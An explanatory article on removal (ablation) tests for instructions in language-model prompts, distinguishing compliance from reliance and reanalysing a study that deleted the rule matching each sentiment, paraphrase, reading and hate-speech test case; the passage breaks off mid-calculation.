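# When a Relevant Instruction Is Removed from the Prompt and the Model's Answer Stays the Same

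## What a removal test asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. In casual use a prompt may be a single question, but developers who build products on language models write much longer ones. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions prompts that run to thousands of words. Such prompts tend to start short and grow as the developer adds an instruction for each case they see the model mishandle.

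A removal test, which researchers also call an ablation, removes some of the instructions from a prompt. The tester runs the same input with and without them and compares the answers. The result is puzzling when the tester removes an instruction that plainly bears on the input and the answer stays the same. Sometimes this happens because the model was ignoring the instruction, but the test alone doesn't show that. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

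Sentiment analysis makes a convenient example. The task is to decide whether a piece of text expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Someone who wants a language model to do this can open the prompt with a description of the task ("Is the sentiment of the following sentence positive, negative or neutral?") and put some rules beneath it:

- nationality should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment
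- typos should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment
- present sentiment should outweigh past sentiment

The three rules come from a much longer list that Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote for an experiment with this kind of removal in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023). Each rule is a specification, which is an instruction in a prompt for handling a particular kind of case. All the specifications in a prompt form its specification set. The question at the top is not a specification because it describes the whole task rather than one kind of case. Many prompts also contain a few worked examples, which are sentences with the right label already attached. These can also affect the answer, but they are not specifications.

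The input, which is the sentence the model has to label, comes below the rules. The label the model produces is its prediction, or answer. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes the test sentence "The company is Australian", for which the correct label is neutral. The rule about nationality is relevant to this input, unlike the rules about typos and past feelings, so it is the applicable specification.

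In symbols, let x be the input, S the specification set and s the applicable specification. Write f(x, S) for the model's answer to x when the prompt contains all of S, and S ∖ {s} for the set that remains once s is gone. The removal test then compares

f(x, S) with f(x, S ∖ {s}).

Everything else stays fixed: the model, the task description, the worked examples and the sentence. (Luz de Araujo and Roth also use the letter f, but for the step that assembles the prompt, not for the model's answer.) A single removal deletes one specification, while a joint removal deletes a group of them, R, so that the second term becomes f(x, S ∖ R). If R is the whole of S, the prompt contains only the task description, any worked examples and the sentence.

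Language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce "neutral" on one run and "negative" on the next, so a tester who compares single runs may mistake chance for an effect. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, define influence in a way that accounts for this. They study information that accompanies a question, such as an answer the user suggests, but the same structure can be applied to rules. They take one answer with the information and four without it. The information counts as influential if the answer given with it agrees with what the information pointed to, and at most one of the four answers without it does. It counts as non-influential if the answer given with it does not agree, or if at least three of the four answers without it do. If the answer given with it agrees and exactly two of the four without it do, they leave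 the case unscored. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, use a simpler rule for one of their tasks. They sample several answers under each version of the prompt and check whether the most common one has changed.

Researchers rarely test only one sentence. They work with a functionality, which is a group of test cases that check one specific behaviour, such as handling negation or ignoring nationality. The pass rate is the percentage of these test cases that the model gets right, and the flip rate is the percentage whose answer changes after a removal. The pass rate can stay the same even when answers change. Suppose a functionality has 100 sentences and the model labels 80 correctly with the rule in place. When the tester deletes the rule, ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right. The pass rate is still 80 percent but the flip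 rate is 20 percent, so someone who looked only at the pass rate would think the deletion had done nothing.

### Compliance and reliance

Most of the confusion about unchanged answers comes from conflating compliance with reliance. An answer complies with a specification if it satisfies it, whatever produced the answer, and relies on the specification if it depends on the specification being in the prompt. A single answer is enough to check compliance, but checking reliance requires comparing the model's answers with and without the specification.

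A model can have either property without the other. With "The company is Australian" as the input, and setting chance variation aside, the possibilities look like this:

| Answer with the nationality rule | Answer without it | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | negative | yes | yes |
| neutral | neutral | yes | no |
| positive | neutral | no | yes |
| negative | negative | no | no |

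In the neutral/neutral pair, which matters most for what follows, the model does exactly what the rule requires both with the rule and without it. A developer who looks only at answers under the full prompt cannot tell this pair from neutral/negative, where the model makes a mistake once the rule is removed.

The pair positive/neutral looks odd but is possible. The word "nationality" in the rule might give "Australian" more weight in the prediction, in which case the answer would depend on the rule while violating it. Zhou and colleagues would not count this as influence, because they require the final answer to match the one the information points to. Their notion is therefore narrower than reliance as the table defines it, so a figure for one may not hold for the other.

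The table simplifies the rule that nationality is irrelevant. Strictly, the rule requires only that "The company is Australian" and "The company is Turkish" get the same label. A model that labelled every sentence about a company positive would meet that requirement and still be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues check the requirement directly with an invariance test, which changes a detail that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. For the Australian company, a single label, neutral, can stand in for that comparison because no word in the sentence other than the nationality carries any sentiment.

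Reliance, in this sense, is also a fact about answers, not about the computation that produces them. Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that their measure captures dependence and not internal reliance. A driver on a lane too narrow and winding for anyone to exceed 30 miles an hour might read a 30 sign at the entrance and intend to obey it. If the sign were removed, the driver would go no faster. The driver's speed does not depend on the sign, even though the driver took notice of it. Similarly, a model's computation might use the nationality rule when the rule is in the prompt and reach "neutral" by another route when it is not. A removal test cannot distinguish that model from one in which the rule has no effect on the computation.

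Reliance on an instruction, measured over many trials, is a matter of degree. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure it for robot-control models that act on written commands. They run each scene once with the right command and once with the command for a different task, and score both runs on the original task. The drop in the success rate, divided by the success rate under the right command, gives the share of success that depends on the command. If a robot succeeded in 80 percent of trials with the right command and in 60 percent with a wrong one, the share would be (80 − 60) / 80, or one quarter. This share is an upper bound, because a wrong command can mislead the robot as well as deprive it of the right one.

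### Whether the correct answer changes too

In the example so far, the correct label for the test sentence is neutral with or without the rule. Some rules change the correct label, and an unchanged answer after removing one of them means something quite different.

The correct sentiment label for "The company is Australian" is "neutral", with or without the nationality rule in the prompt. Being Australian is neither praise nor blame, so anyone who understands sentiment would choose that label without being told. A model that still answers "neutral" after a tester deletes the rule is right both times, so the unchanged answer is harmless. A change, say to "negative", would be worrying because it would show that the model needed a written reminder to avoid an error.

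A company that wants every message about a refund to reach its complaints team might add a different rule to the prompt: label every sentence that mentions a refund as negative. For the input "My refund came through today, thank you!", the correct label is then negative, but only because of the rule. If the rule is removed, the correct label becomes positive, and a model that still answers "negative" is making a mistake.

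Let y(x, S) be the correct answer to x under the specifications S, and let s be the deleted rule. For the nationality rule, y(x, S) and y(x, S ∖ {s}) are the same. For the refund rule they differ, so a model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong at least once. If it answers "negative" both times, it is wrong after the deletion, and if it answers "positive" both times, it is wrong before the deletion. With the nationality rule, an unchanged answer doesn't guarantee a mistake, although a model that answers "negative" both times is wrong both times.

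Safety filters provide real cases where removing an instruction changes the correct answer. A guard model is a classifier that screens messages, sometimes against a list of rules that the operator writes. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) delete only the rule that a message breaks, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. A tester can also change the correct answer by replacing an instruction instead of deleting it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) pairs each input with an ordinary instruction and then with one that sets a different, clearly defined objective. A model that still gives the ordinary answer under the second instruction has not followed it.

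Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between invariance tests and directional tests, both of which alter the input. In a directional test, the prediction should move in a known way. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a message addressed to an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. In both kinds of test, the tester decides what should happen before running the model. Removal tests also need this step, but it is easier to neglect because deleting a line from a prompt seems neutral, with an obvious baseline.

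Removing a rule does not always leave a single correct answer. Take the rule that present sentiment should outweigh past sentiment, and the sentence "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." With the rule in place, the label is positive. Without it, most people would probably still say positive, but one could argue for neutral because the sentence reports one feeling of each kind. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Deleting a rule can make a prompt underspecified in this way. An unchanged answer is then one of several acceptable answers and is not evidence of error.

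Whether the correct answer changes depends on what the words of the task mean and what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, so a tester cannot determine this from the model's behaviour.

### Why an answer might stay the same

When the answer stays the same after the applicable rule is deleted, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may hold at once. One is redundancy, where something else in the prompt or its surroundings is enough to produce the same answer. For example, another rule on Luz de Araujo and Roth's list, that neutral words in context should be neutral, also covers the Australian company. Another is default behaviour, which is what the model does when given no rule on the matter. For a sentence this bland, the default may well be to answer "neutral". The third is that the answer never depended on the rule even where it should have, either because the model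 disregards the rule or because it uses a shortcut, a cue that often gives the right answer without applying the rule, such as treating any very short sentence as neutral.

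## The experiment that removed the instruction matching each test case

Luz de Araujo and Roth posted the study behind the sentiment rules in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They deleted the rule that matched each test case and found that scores changed much less than one might expect. They had set out to learn whether a developer could correct a model's particular weaknesses by writing rules into the prompt, and whether rules aimed at some weaknesses would help or harm performance elsewhere.

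The established way to correct such weaknesses was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the cases it gets wrong, but this can backfire. In *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, Luz de Araujo (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the same two researchers fine-tuned a language model named BERT on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. The model then got more than 99 percent of new HateCheck cases right but became worse at judging ordinary tweets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts it catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful, fell from 69.70 to 63.53 percent on one collection and from 71.73 to 66.16 percent on another. Some HateCheck cases disguise hateful words by putting spaces between the letters, and the model learned to treat this spacing as a sign of hate, so it flagged a harmless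 request for a scholarship typed that way.

A rule in a prompt does not change the model itself, so there was reason to hope for less of this damage. Testing this required scores on cases whose rule was absent from the prompt, and deleting the matching rule was a simple way to get them. A stable score was good news for the researchers because it meant that the rules also helped with cases they did not describe.

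The study covers seven models. Five are from Google's Flan-T5 family: Small, with 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Base, Large, XL, and XXL, with 11 billion. The other two are Zephyr, an open model from 2023, and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered in March 2023, which Luz de Araujo and Roth put at 175 billion parameters. Newer models have long superseded all seven, so the numbers below can't be used to estimate how much a current model depends on a rule, but the study's design and reasoning are still useful.

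### Tasks, rules and prompts

The models performed four tasks: sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification (deciding whether two questions have the same meaning), reading comprehension (answering a question from a passage), and hate speech detection. Each task had a test suite, which is a collection of functionalities. Ribeiro and colleagues had built the suites for the first three tasks, and the suite for hate speech detection was HateCheck.

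One of the researchers wrote a specification for each of the 144 functionalities: 38 for sentiment, 53 for paraphrases, 24 for reading and 29 for hate speech. The specifications are short rules, averaging about ten words. One paraphrase rule is that an additional adjective changes a question's meaning, so "Is Susan a lawyer?" and "Is Susan a good lawyer?" are different questions. One reading rule is that first comes before last. The full prompt for a task included all the rules for that task, so a sentence meant to test one sentiment rule was presented with the other 37 sentiment rules as well.

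Luz de Araujo and Roth assembled their prompts from modules:

- a task description, which every prompt included
- the specifications
- four worked examples, drawn at random from ordinary training data for the task
- a request for a rationale, in which the model had to name the rules that applied and explain them before answering

Switching the optional modules on and off allowed comparisons between prompts that differed in only one part. In another version, ChatGPT wrote the rules. The models always output the most probable next word, which removes most of the chance variation between runs, and each reported score comes from a single run.

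The removal test compares four conditions. One of the sentences for the nationality rule is "Timothy is a Bangladeshi priest." That rule belongs to a functionality class, a group of functionalities with a common theme, here fairness. The conditions for this sentence are as follows.

| Condition | Number of rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No specifications | 0 | the whole list |
| All specifications | 38 | nothing |
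| All but the applicable one | 37 | the nationality rule |
| All but its class | 34 | the rules on nationality, race, religion and sexual orientation |

In the earlier notation, the four conditions are f(x, ∅), f(x, S), f(x, S ∖ {s}) and f(x, S ∖ R), where R is the class of the applicable rule. The third condition is a single removal and the fourth is a joint removal.

The scoring matters for what follows. For each condition, the researchers averaged the pass rates of all the functionalities in a suite. They then combined this suite score with the model's score on an ordinary dataset for the same task, such as sentences from film reviews. If P is the suite score and D the dataset score, the combined score is their harmonic mean,

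G = 2DP / (D + P),

which lies closer to the lower of the two. A film-review sentence belongs to no functionality and so has no applicable rule to delete. The same D therefore enters the combined score in all three conditions that include rules, and only P can change.

### What happened to the scores

Adding rules helped only the larger models. The cleanest comparison comes from prompts with worked examples in the 2023 version of the study, which did not yet include Zephyr. Adding the full set or a reduced set of rules to these prompts lowered the average combined score of Flan-T5-Small, Base and Large by 0.10, 1.60 and 0.70 points, and raised it for XL, XXL and ChatGPT by 1.17, 1.34 and 1.29. Luz de Araujo suggests that the rules may have distracted the less capable models.

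These are ChatGPT's combined scores, in percent, for prompts without worked examples. Hate speech has two rows because the researchers used two tweet datasets, Davidson and Founta.

| Task | No rules | All rules | Applicable rule removed | Its class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.07 | 89.40 | 87.05 | 88.77 |
| Paraphrases | 74.82 | 75.50 | 74.03 | 73.69 |
| Reading | 14.36 | 19.28 | 19.69 | 20.80 |
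| Hate speech (Davidson) | 23.53 | 24.72 | 24.67 | 24.67 |
| Hate speech (Founta) | 38.63 | 43.23 | 43.07 | 43.05 |

On sentiment, deleting the applicable rule lowered ChatGPT's score by 2.35 points, while deleting the whole class of rules it belonged to lowered the score by only 0.63. If each rule helped independently, deleting the whole class should have lowered the score at least as much as deleting the one rule.

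ChatGPT also did better on sentiment with no rules. This may be partly because the film-review dataset allows only positive and negative labels, whereas many of the rules call for neutral. For example, one review sentence praises a comedy about mild culture clashes in New Delhi, and its correct label is positive. ChatGPT answered "neutral", citing the rule that neutral words in context should be neutral.

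Averaged across models and prompt types, the differences were even smaller. In the 2023 version, deleting the applicable rule lowered the combined score by 0.51 points on sentiment, 0.35 on paraphrases and less than 0.1 on both hate speech datasets, but raised it by 0.16 on reading. The direction was still fairly consistent. On every task except reading, the full list scored higher than the list without the applicable rule in more than 70 percent of the combinations of model and prompt type.

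The effect is clearest for Flan-T5-Large on sentiment. The full list of rules raised its combined score from 80.21 to 83.99. The gain remained when the rule that applied to each test was removed, with a score of 84.06.

### The set and its most relevant member

In the revised version, Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged each functionality's score across models. They computed how much this average gained over the prompt without rules when the whole list was present, when the applicable rule was missing, and when its class was missing. Then they ranked the functionalities by each gain and compared the rankings.

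Deleting a functionality's own rule barely changed the ranking of functionalities by gain. The correlation between the gains with the full list and the gains without the applicable rule was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With the whole class missing, it was 0.85. The functionalities that improved with the full list mostly improved without their own rule too, and those that got worse mostly did so either way. If a functionality had improved mainly because of its own rule, deleting that rule should have removed the improvement and lowered the functionality's rank.

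Luz de Araujo and Roth concluded that the full set of specifications matters more than the single most relevant one. They argue that the specifications interact, and that a model's behaviour on a given sentence depends on the combination in the prompt. This would explain why deleting one specification has only a modest effect, since nearly all of the combination remains.

Adding the full list of rules raised one functionality's average score by 35.05 points and lowered another's by 37.37. But no functionality lost more than 10.16 points when its own rule was removed.

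### Rules that help and rules that mislead

The functionality that gained 35.05 points contains pairs of questions that begin with different but irrelevant remarks. One question reads "My pet rat eats bananas. Is it normal for animals to eat bananas?" and the other is the same except that the pet is a squirrel. Without rules, Zephyr judged that the two questions had different meanings. With the list of rules in the prompt, it cited the rule that such opening remarks make no difference unless the question refers to them, and answered correctly.

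The functionality that lost 37.37 points tests pronouns. Asking whether he would reject her is not the same as asking whether she would reject him, and ChatGPT got this right without any rules in the prompt. With the full list, it answered that the questions meant the same, even though the list included a rule covering this difference. It cited another rule, which says that the order of the two questions is irrelevant, and treated the gender of the pronouns as irrelevant too.

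The loss of 10.16 points came from test sentences that were single positive words, such as "perfect". The applicable rule says that single positive words should be labelled positive. Without it, ChatGPT applied the neighbouring rule about single neutral words, described "perfect" as one of them, and answered "neutral". The missing rule's main use here was to stop the model from misapplying another rule. A developer who tested "perfect" with an empty rule list might conclude that the rule was unnecessary and then cause an error by deleting it from the full list.

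A similar effect helps explain why deleting a whole class of rules can do less harm than deleting one rule. The exchange "Do I think this is an Indian airline? Yes" expresses no feeling, and under the rule written for it, answering yes to a neutral question leaves it neutral. Under a related rule, answering yes affirms the question's sentiment. With both rules in the prompt, ChatGPT sometimes cited the related rule and answered "positive". Deleting only the rule about neutral questions left the misleading rule in place, and the functionality's average score fell by about 7 points. Deleting the whole class removed both rules, and the score rose to almost 10 points above its level with the full list.

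The rules in a class could also help collectively. Removing all the fairness rules lowered the score on the sexual orientation functionality by 7.56 points, because models began to attach good or bad sentiment to people's identities. In other cases, a neighbouring rule led the model to the right answer, or a rule with identical wording remained after the deletion. These examples support the idea that a rule's effect depends on the other rules in the prompt. But the researchers picked them from the extremes, so they don't show how common each kind of interaction is.

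### Naming the right rule and passing the test

Some prompts also asked the model for a rationale, which shows whether it named the right rule. If models worked by finding the applicable rule and applying it, a model that named the right rule should be much more likely to pass the test.

Requesting rationales mostly made performance worse. ChatGPT's combined score on sentiment with all the rules fell from 89.40 to 72.77. The Flan-T5 models generally wrote no rationales, although XXL sometimes copied out the list. ChatGPT did write them, but in up to 17 percent of sentiment cases they were so long that it reached the length limit before answering. Excluding the unfinished answers improved the scores, but they were still lower than without the request for rationales.

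ChatGPT named the applicable rule more often than chance on every task, but this was only weakly related to whether it passed. Luz de Araujo and Roth correlated how well ChatGPT identified the rule for each functionality with its pass rate there. Without worked examples, the correlations were 0.36 for sentiment, 0.22 for paraphrases, 0.23 for hate speech and −0.40 for reading, where better identification went with worse answers. With worked examples, they were between 0.19 and 0.23. The link was weaker still for individual test cases, with no correlation above 0.27. The strongest correlation, −0.40, accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in pass rates.

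The researchers also read 40 rationales, ten from each suite, and judged 21 of them correct. Every correct rationale led to a correct answer, but so did 70 percent of the faulty ones. In one reading test, the passage says that Jessica is an editor and is Pakistani, and the question asks for her nationality. ChatGPT answered correctly but cited the rule that "she" refers to female names. It cited the nationality rule for "Megan is a Taoist speaker", treating Taoism as a nationality, and answered "neutral". The most common fault, with ten cases, was applying a rule that did not fit the input.

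ChatGPT's answers may still have depended on the rules, because the measure of whether it cited the right ones was noisy. The scoring counted only one rule as correct for each test case, the one written for its functionality, although several rules often apply to the same sentence. For one tweet to an airline, ChatGPT listed eleven rules, most of them about details such as usernames and numbers that should not affect sentiment. If exactly one of the eleven counts as correct, precision is 1/11, recall is 1, and the F1 score is about 0.17, even though ChatGPT found the right rule. This noise would weaken any correlation. Even so, the results show that a model's citation of a rule is not proof that its answer depended on it.

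Some evidence also suggests that the content of the applicable rule affected ChatGPT's answers. The researchers graded the rules that ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT's pass rate on a functionality tended to be lower when the matching rule contained a significant error than when the rule was sound. The same groups of functionalities had similar pass rates when the prompt contained no rules, so a difference in difficulty does not obviously explain the gap.

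### How well the conclusion holds up

The checks that follow are an independent analysis of the published design and numbers, not Luz de Araujo and Roth's own.

The correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 compare rankings, so they do not reflect losses that all functionalities share. If deleting the applicable rule lowered every functionality's score by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, even though every rule had mattered a great deal. The correlations show that the same functionalities gain or lose in both conditions, but not how much of the gain remains without the applicable rule.

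The correlations between the two gains are also inflated because both gains subtract the same baseline. Let A be a functionality's score with all the rules, B its score with no rules, and C its score without the applicable rule. The two gains are A − B and C − B. A low B makes both gains large and a high B makes both small, whatever the rules do.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Assume that A, B and C are independent and normally distributed with the same variance σ². The covariance of the two gains is then σ², because B is all they have in common, and each gain has variance 2σ². Their ordinary correlation is σ² / 2σ² = 1/2. Kendall's coefficient, a standard measure of rank correlation, is (2/π) arcsin(r) for normal variables with correlation r, which here gives

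(2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3.

Kendall's coefficient measures how often two rankings put a pair of functionalities in the same order. Half of the pairs agree at a coefficient of zero, two thirds at 1/3, and about 94 percent at 0.89. Under these assumptions, the shared baseline would give otherwise unrelated scores a coefficient of 1/3, so 0.89 should be compared with 1/3 rather than zero. It is still much higher, so the shared baseline alone cannot account for the result.

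Much of the remaining agreement could come from models that made little use of the rules' content. The averages include Flan-T5-Small, whose combined score on sentiment was 72.65 both without rules and with all of them, and 72.52 with all but the applicable one. If a model reacts only to the presence of a long list, for example by answering "neutral" more often, its scores shift in the same way whether or not the list includes the applicable rule. Including such models in the averages makes the two rankings more similar.

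Averaging across models also makes the effect of a single rule look smaller. If only two of the seven models depended on the rule about single positive words, an average loss of 10.16 points would mean that each of those two lost about 36 points, as much as the biggest effects in the list. The published average could equally come from a small loss in every model.

Luz de Araujo and Roth examined whether prompt length explained performance and found a correlation of −0.02, which makes length by itself an unlikely cause. This correlation doesn't separate the effect of the other rules' meaning from the effect of being given any list of rules. That would take a control, such as a list of irrelevant rules.

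The study also reports pass rates, not flip rates, so we can't tell how many answers changed. Two runs that each pass 80 of 100 test cases can differ on as many as 40 of them, if no case fails in both. Pass rates are even less informative for invariance tests, which make up about a third of the sentiment functionalities, because, as Luz de Araujo points out, a model can pass all of them by giving the same output every time. A model that called every priest "neutral" with the nationality rule in the prompt and "positive" without it would have a perfect pass rate in both conditions.

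The combined score can also hide large changes in pass rates. It is a harmonic mean, so when the dataset score is low, it stays low almost regardless of the suite score. With a dataset score of 0.15, a fall in the suite score from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers the combined score only from 25.3 to 24.7 percent. The hate speech results are close to this case. ChatGPT's combined score of 24.72 on the Davidson tweets implies a dataset score between 0.14 and 0.15 if its suite score was above 0.8. The drop of 0.05 points after the deletion then corresponds to a drop of one to two points in the average pass rate. Flan-T5-Small's combined score on hate speech was zero in every condition, so it could not have shown any effect on the suite.

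The same formula makes the sentiment result look larger. ChatGPT's combined score fell from 89.40 to 87.05, which means its average pass rate fell by between 4 and 6 points, whatever its dataset score was. The joint removal lowered the pass rate by between 1 and 2 points. It is unclear whether either drop exceeds chance variation, because the significance tests compare each condition with the prompt without rules, not with the full list.

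ChatGPT's results on paraphrases fit the conclusion least well. With worked examples in the prompt, the full list raised its combined score from 77.30 to 80.11, a gain of 2.81 points. Removing the applicable rule lowered the score to 78.01, which erased three quarters of that gain. Without worked examples, the full list raised the score by 0.68 points, but the list without the applicable rule left it 0.79 points below the baseline. On this task, the applicable rule contributed more to ChatGPT's score than the other 52 combined, the reverse of Flan-T5-Large's result on sentiment.

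## When other text in the prompt does the same job

The simplest form of redundancy is a prompt that contains the same rule twice, and the lists that Luz de Araujo and Roth published in their appendix have many such repeats. In the paraphrase list, "synonyms do not change question meaning" appears three times and "questions about different people have different meanings" five times. The repeats arose because several functionalities can test the same point. For example, one synonym functionality uses questions of the form "How can I become more …?", while another swaps synonyms in real pairs of questions. Counting the entries gives these figures:

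| Task | Rules | Distinct wordings | Rules worded exactly like another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 38 | 37 | 2 |
| Paraphrases | 53 | 40 | 21 |
| Reading | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 29 | 29 | 0 |

The prompts seem to have kept these repeats, judging by the rule numbers ChatGPT often cited when it explained its answers. On paraphrases, it cited rule 16 for the point that paraphrases preserve a question's meaning. That rule is sixteenth in the published list but would be thirteenth without the repeats. On reading, it cited rule 16 for the point that first comes before last, which would be rule 15 without them.

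It matters more whether the removal test deleted every copy of a repeated rule, and one published answer shows that it did not always do so. In that example, ChatGPT had to decide whether "What are things an assistant should worry about?" means the same as the question with "should not". The applicable rule, that a verb and its negation have different meanings, appears in the prompt as both rule 34 and rule 35. Rule 35 is the copy written for the functionality being tested. With the applicable rule removed, ChatGPT still cited "rule 34", described it correctly and gave the right answer. One case can't prove that the code treated all repeats this way, but it is consistent with the paper's description of the procedure, in which the researchers remove the first instruction for an input from the first functionality.

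If they did this throughout, the prompt without the applicable rule still contained that rule word for word for 27 of the 144 functionalities. A stable score on those 27 is no evidence about whether the model needed the rule.

A second copy did not always help. On the "worry" functionality, the average pass rate was 1.87 points lower with both copies in the prompt than with one. In one answer with both copies, ChatGPT treated "worry" and "not worry" as antonyms, took the "not" to cancel the difference, and answered that the questions meant the same thing.

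Exact repeats cannot explain all of Luz de Araujo and Roth's result. The sentiment list repeats only one rule, about typos, and removing the applicable rule usually made little difference there too. The paraphrase list has by far the most repeats, yet it is the task where removing a single rule erased most of ChatGPT's gain from the rules.

Repeats also occur in commercial prompts. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analysed the 1,490-line system prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used in February 2026. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before the user's messages. Mason found 13 overlaps, where the same constraint appears in two or three places with slightly different wording. The rule to read a file before editing it appears in a general section on behaviour and again in the descriptions of two tools. The security policy appears twice word for word. Mason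 did not run removal tests, but a tester who deleted one statement of the file-reading rule would leave two others in place.

### Rules that overlap without matching

Some rules cover others without repeating them. Under one reading rule, if A is more X than B, then B is more of the opposite of X than A. For instance, if Kevin is nicer than Amanda, then Amanda is nastier than Kevin. The next rule includes all of this and adds that A is less of the opposite than B. Deleting the shorter rule therefore removes no information from the prompt, but deleting the longer one loses the added clause.

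A rule can also stand in for another that it does not logically imply. "We found this company." belongs to the functionality whose rule is that neutral words in context should be neutral. After the researchers removed that rule, ChatGPT applied the rule about single neutral words to the word "this" and answered "neutral". That rule doesn't really fit, since the input is a whole sentence, but it led to the right label. When the researchers removed the whole class, which contained both rules, ChatGPT cited the rule that the speaker's sentiment outweighs other people's and answered "positive". The functionality's average pass rate was 6.59 points lower after the class removal than after the single removal.

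The remaining rules can also replace the missing one more loosely, by showing a pattern that it would have followed. Thirteen of the 38 sentiment rules, covering names, locations, numbers, typos, race, religion and more, end with the words "should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment". If a tester deletes the nationality rule, the other twelve still suggest that incidental details about a person don't affect the label. The race rule doesn't logically imply the nationality rule, but a reader would probably infer it. ChatGPT made a similar inference by mistake when it applied the nationality rule to a Taoist. That reasoning would have produced the right answer even if the religion rule had been missing.

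Five rules in the hate speech list follow a similar pattern. They all treat disguised hateful language as hateful and differ only in the disguise: missing letters, swapped letters, numbers in place of letters, added spaces or missing spaces. A reader could guess any one of these rules from the other four.

The published experiment does not measure how much such patterns influence the model's answer. Its class removal for nationality left nine of the thirteen "irrelevant" rules in the prompt. A direct test would delete all thirteen at once and compare the result with deleting thirteen rules of other kinds.

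### What labels and worked examples reveal

A rule can supply information that is useful beyond the case it covers. Suppose a prompt asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and one rule is that a "no" in reply to a neutral question should be labeled neutral. That rule covers a rare kind of exchange, but it also shows that a third label exists. Ten of Luz de Araujo and Roth's 38 sentiment rules mention "neutral" as a possible sentiment. Deleting any one of them, including the one that applies to the input, leaves nine that reveal the label.

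For the sentences in the test suite, the question listed all three labels, so "neutral" was still in the prompt without the rules. For film reviews, the question listed only "positive" and "negative", and the worked examples used only those two labels. ChatGPT's answer of "neutral" for the New Delhi comedy therefore seems to have come from the rules.

An older experiment separated the effect of naming the labels from the effect of explaining them. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, studied a public collection of several hundred language tasks, each with a written definition. They sorted the text of the definitions into eight types:

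- the main description of the input
- further details about the input
- the action to perform
- mentions of the input within that action
- the main description of the output
- further details about the output
- the list of labels
- the definitions of the labels

They then deleted one or more types from all the definitions, retrained the models on what was left, and tested them on held-out tasks with the same deletions. The models were small by present standards; the largest, T5-XL, has 3 billion parameters.

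The scores are Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's output and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. T5-XL scored 53.63 with full definitions and 44.26 with only two worked examples and no definitions. Deleting everything about the input from the definitions lowered the score only to 51.61, while deleting all the label information lowered it to 43.85, about the same as having no definition.

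Deleting the list of labels lowered the score only when the labels were new. On classification tasks with unseen labels, the score fell by 15.85 points. On tasks whose labels had appeared in training, it barely changed (+0.12), because training had made the list redundant. Deleting the definitions of the labels lowered the score in both cases, by 13.21 points with familiar labels and 6.09 with unseen ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that the definitions help a model to separate the different meanings that one label name, such as "yes", has across tasks.

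Yin and colleagues retrained the models without the deleted text, so these numbers do not measure reliance as a removal test would. The retrained models may have learned to manage without that text. A small loss shows that the text is not needed to learn the tasks, but a model trained with it might still depend on it.

In their second experiment, they took models trained on full definitions and, without retraining them, went through each definition phrase by phrase, from larger phrases to smaller ones, permanently deleting a phrase if the model performed no worse without it. This left T5-XL with only 41 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and its score on fresh examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. In some cases, part of a label list was enough, presumably because a model given "Text one" as a possible answer can infer that another is "Text two".

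Unlike a removal test that restores the full prompt each time, successive deletion keeps one of two identical rules, because one copy becomes necessary once the other is deleted. The shortened prompt is still enough for the task, but the order of deletion determines which copy remains, so a surviving phrase was not necessarily more important than one deleted before it.

Yin and colleagues expected some of their conclusions to change with stronger models. The closest recent comparison is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026), which also shortened a prompt by repeatedly deleting parts of it. It tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, all well behind today's leading models, on turning requests for Python code into logical formulas. The prompt gave the model a role, a brief instruction to follow the example format, a worked example and some closing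 constraints, such as not adding explanations.

Alfageeh and colleagues could delete an average of 65.3 percent of a prompt's characters, with a range of 38.4 to 87.3 percent, without changing the output for two test inputs. The shortened prompt that they print omits the role, the task instruction and the closing constraints, and keeps only the identifiers, conditions and formulas from the worked example. The example showed the required format well enough to make the written instructions about it unnecessary.

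Alfageeh and colleagues used only two test inputs, and some of the apparent redundancy did not hold up. When they ran the shortened prompts ten more times with random variation switched off, two of the six models no longer reliably matched the full prompt's output. When they gave each model the prompts shortened for the others, 8 of the 30 pairings produced no usable output, so text that is redundant for one model can be essential for another.

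The two studies' findings on model size seem to conflict, but both can be true. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, deleting the additional details about inputs and outputs lowered T5-XL's score by about 1.5 points and the smaller models' scores by little or nothing, so the larger model made more use of the detail. Alfageeh and colleagues found that the share of the prompt a model could do without rose by about 4.3 percentage points for every 10 billion parameters. A more capable model may gain more from a detail when the prompt includes it and also be better at working it out when the prompt doesn't.

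Neither result shows whether label lists still matter only for unfamiliar labels. Alfageeh and colleagues' task has no labels to choose from, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison between seen and unseen labels on current models.

### Two rules, either of which is enough

A small calculation shows why deleting one rule at a time misses redundancy. Suppose a prompt contains rules A and B, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Let v(T) be 1 if the model answers correctly when the prompt contains the set of rules T, and 0 if it does not. Then

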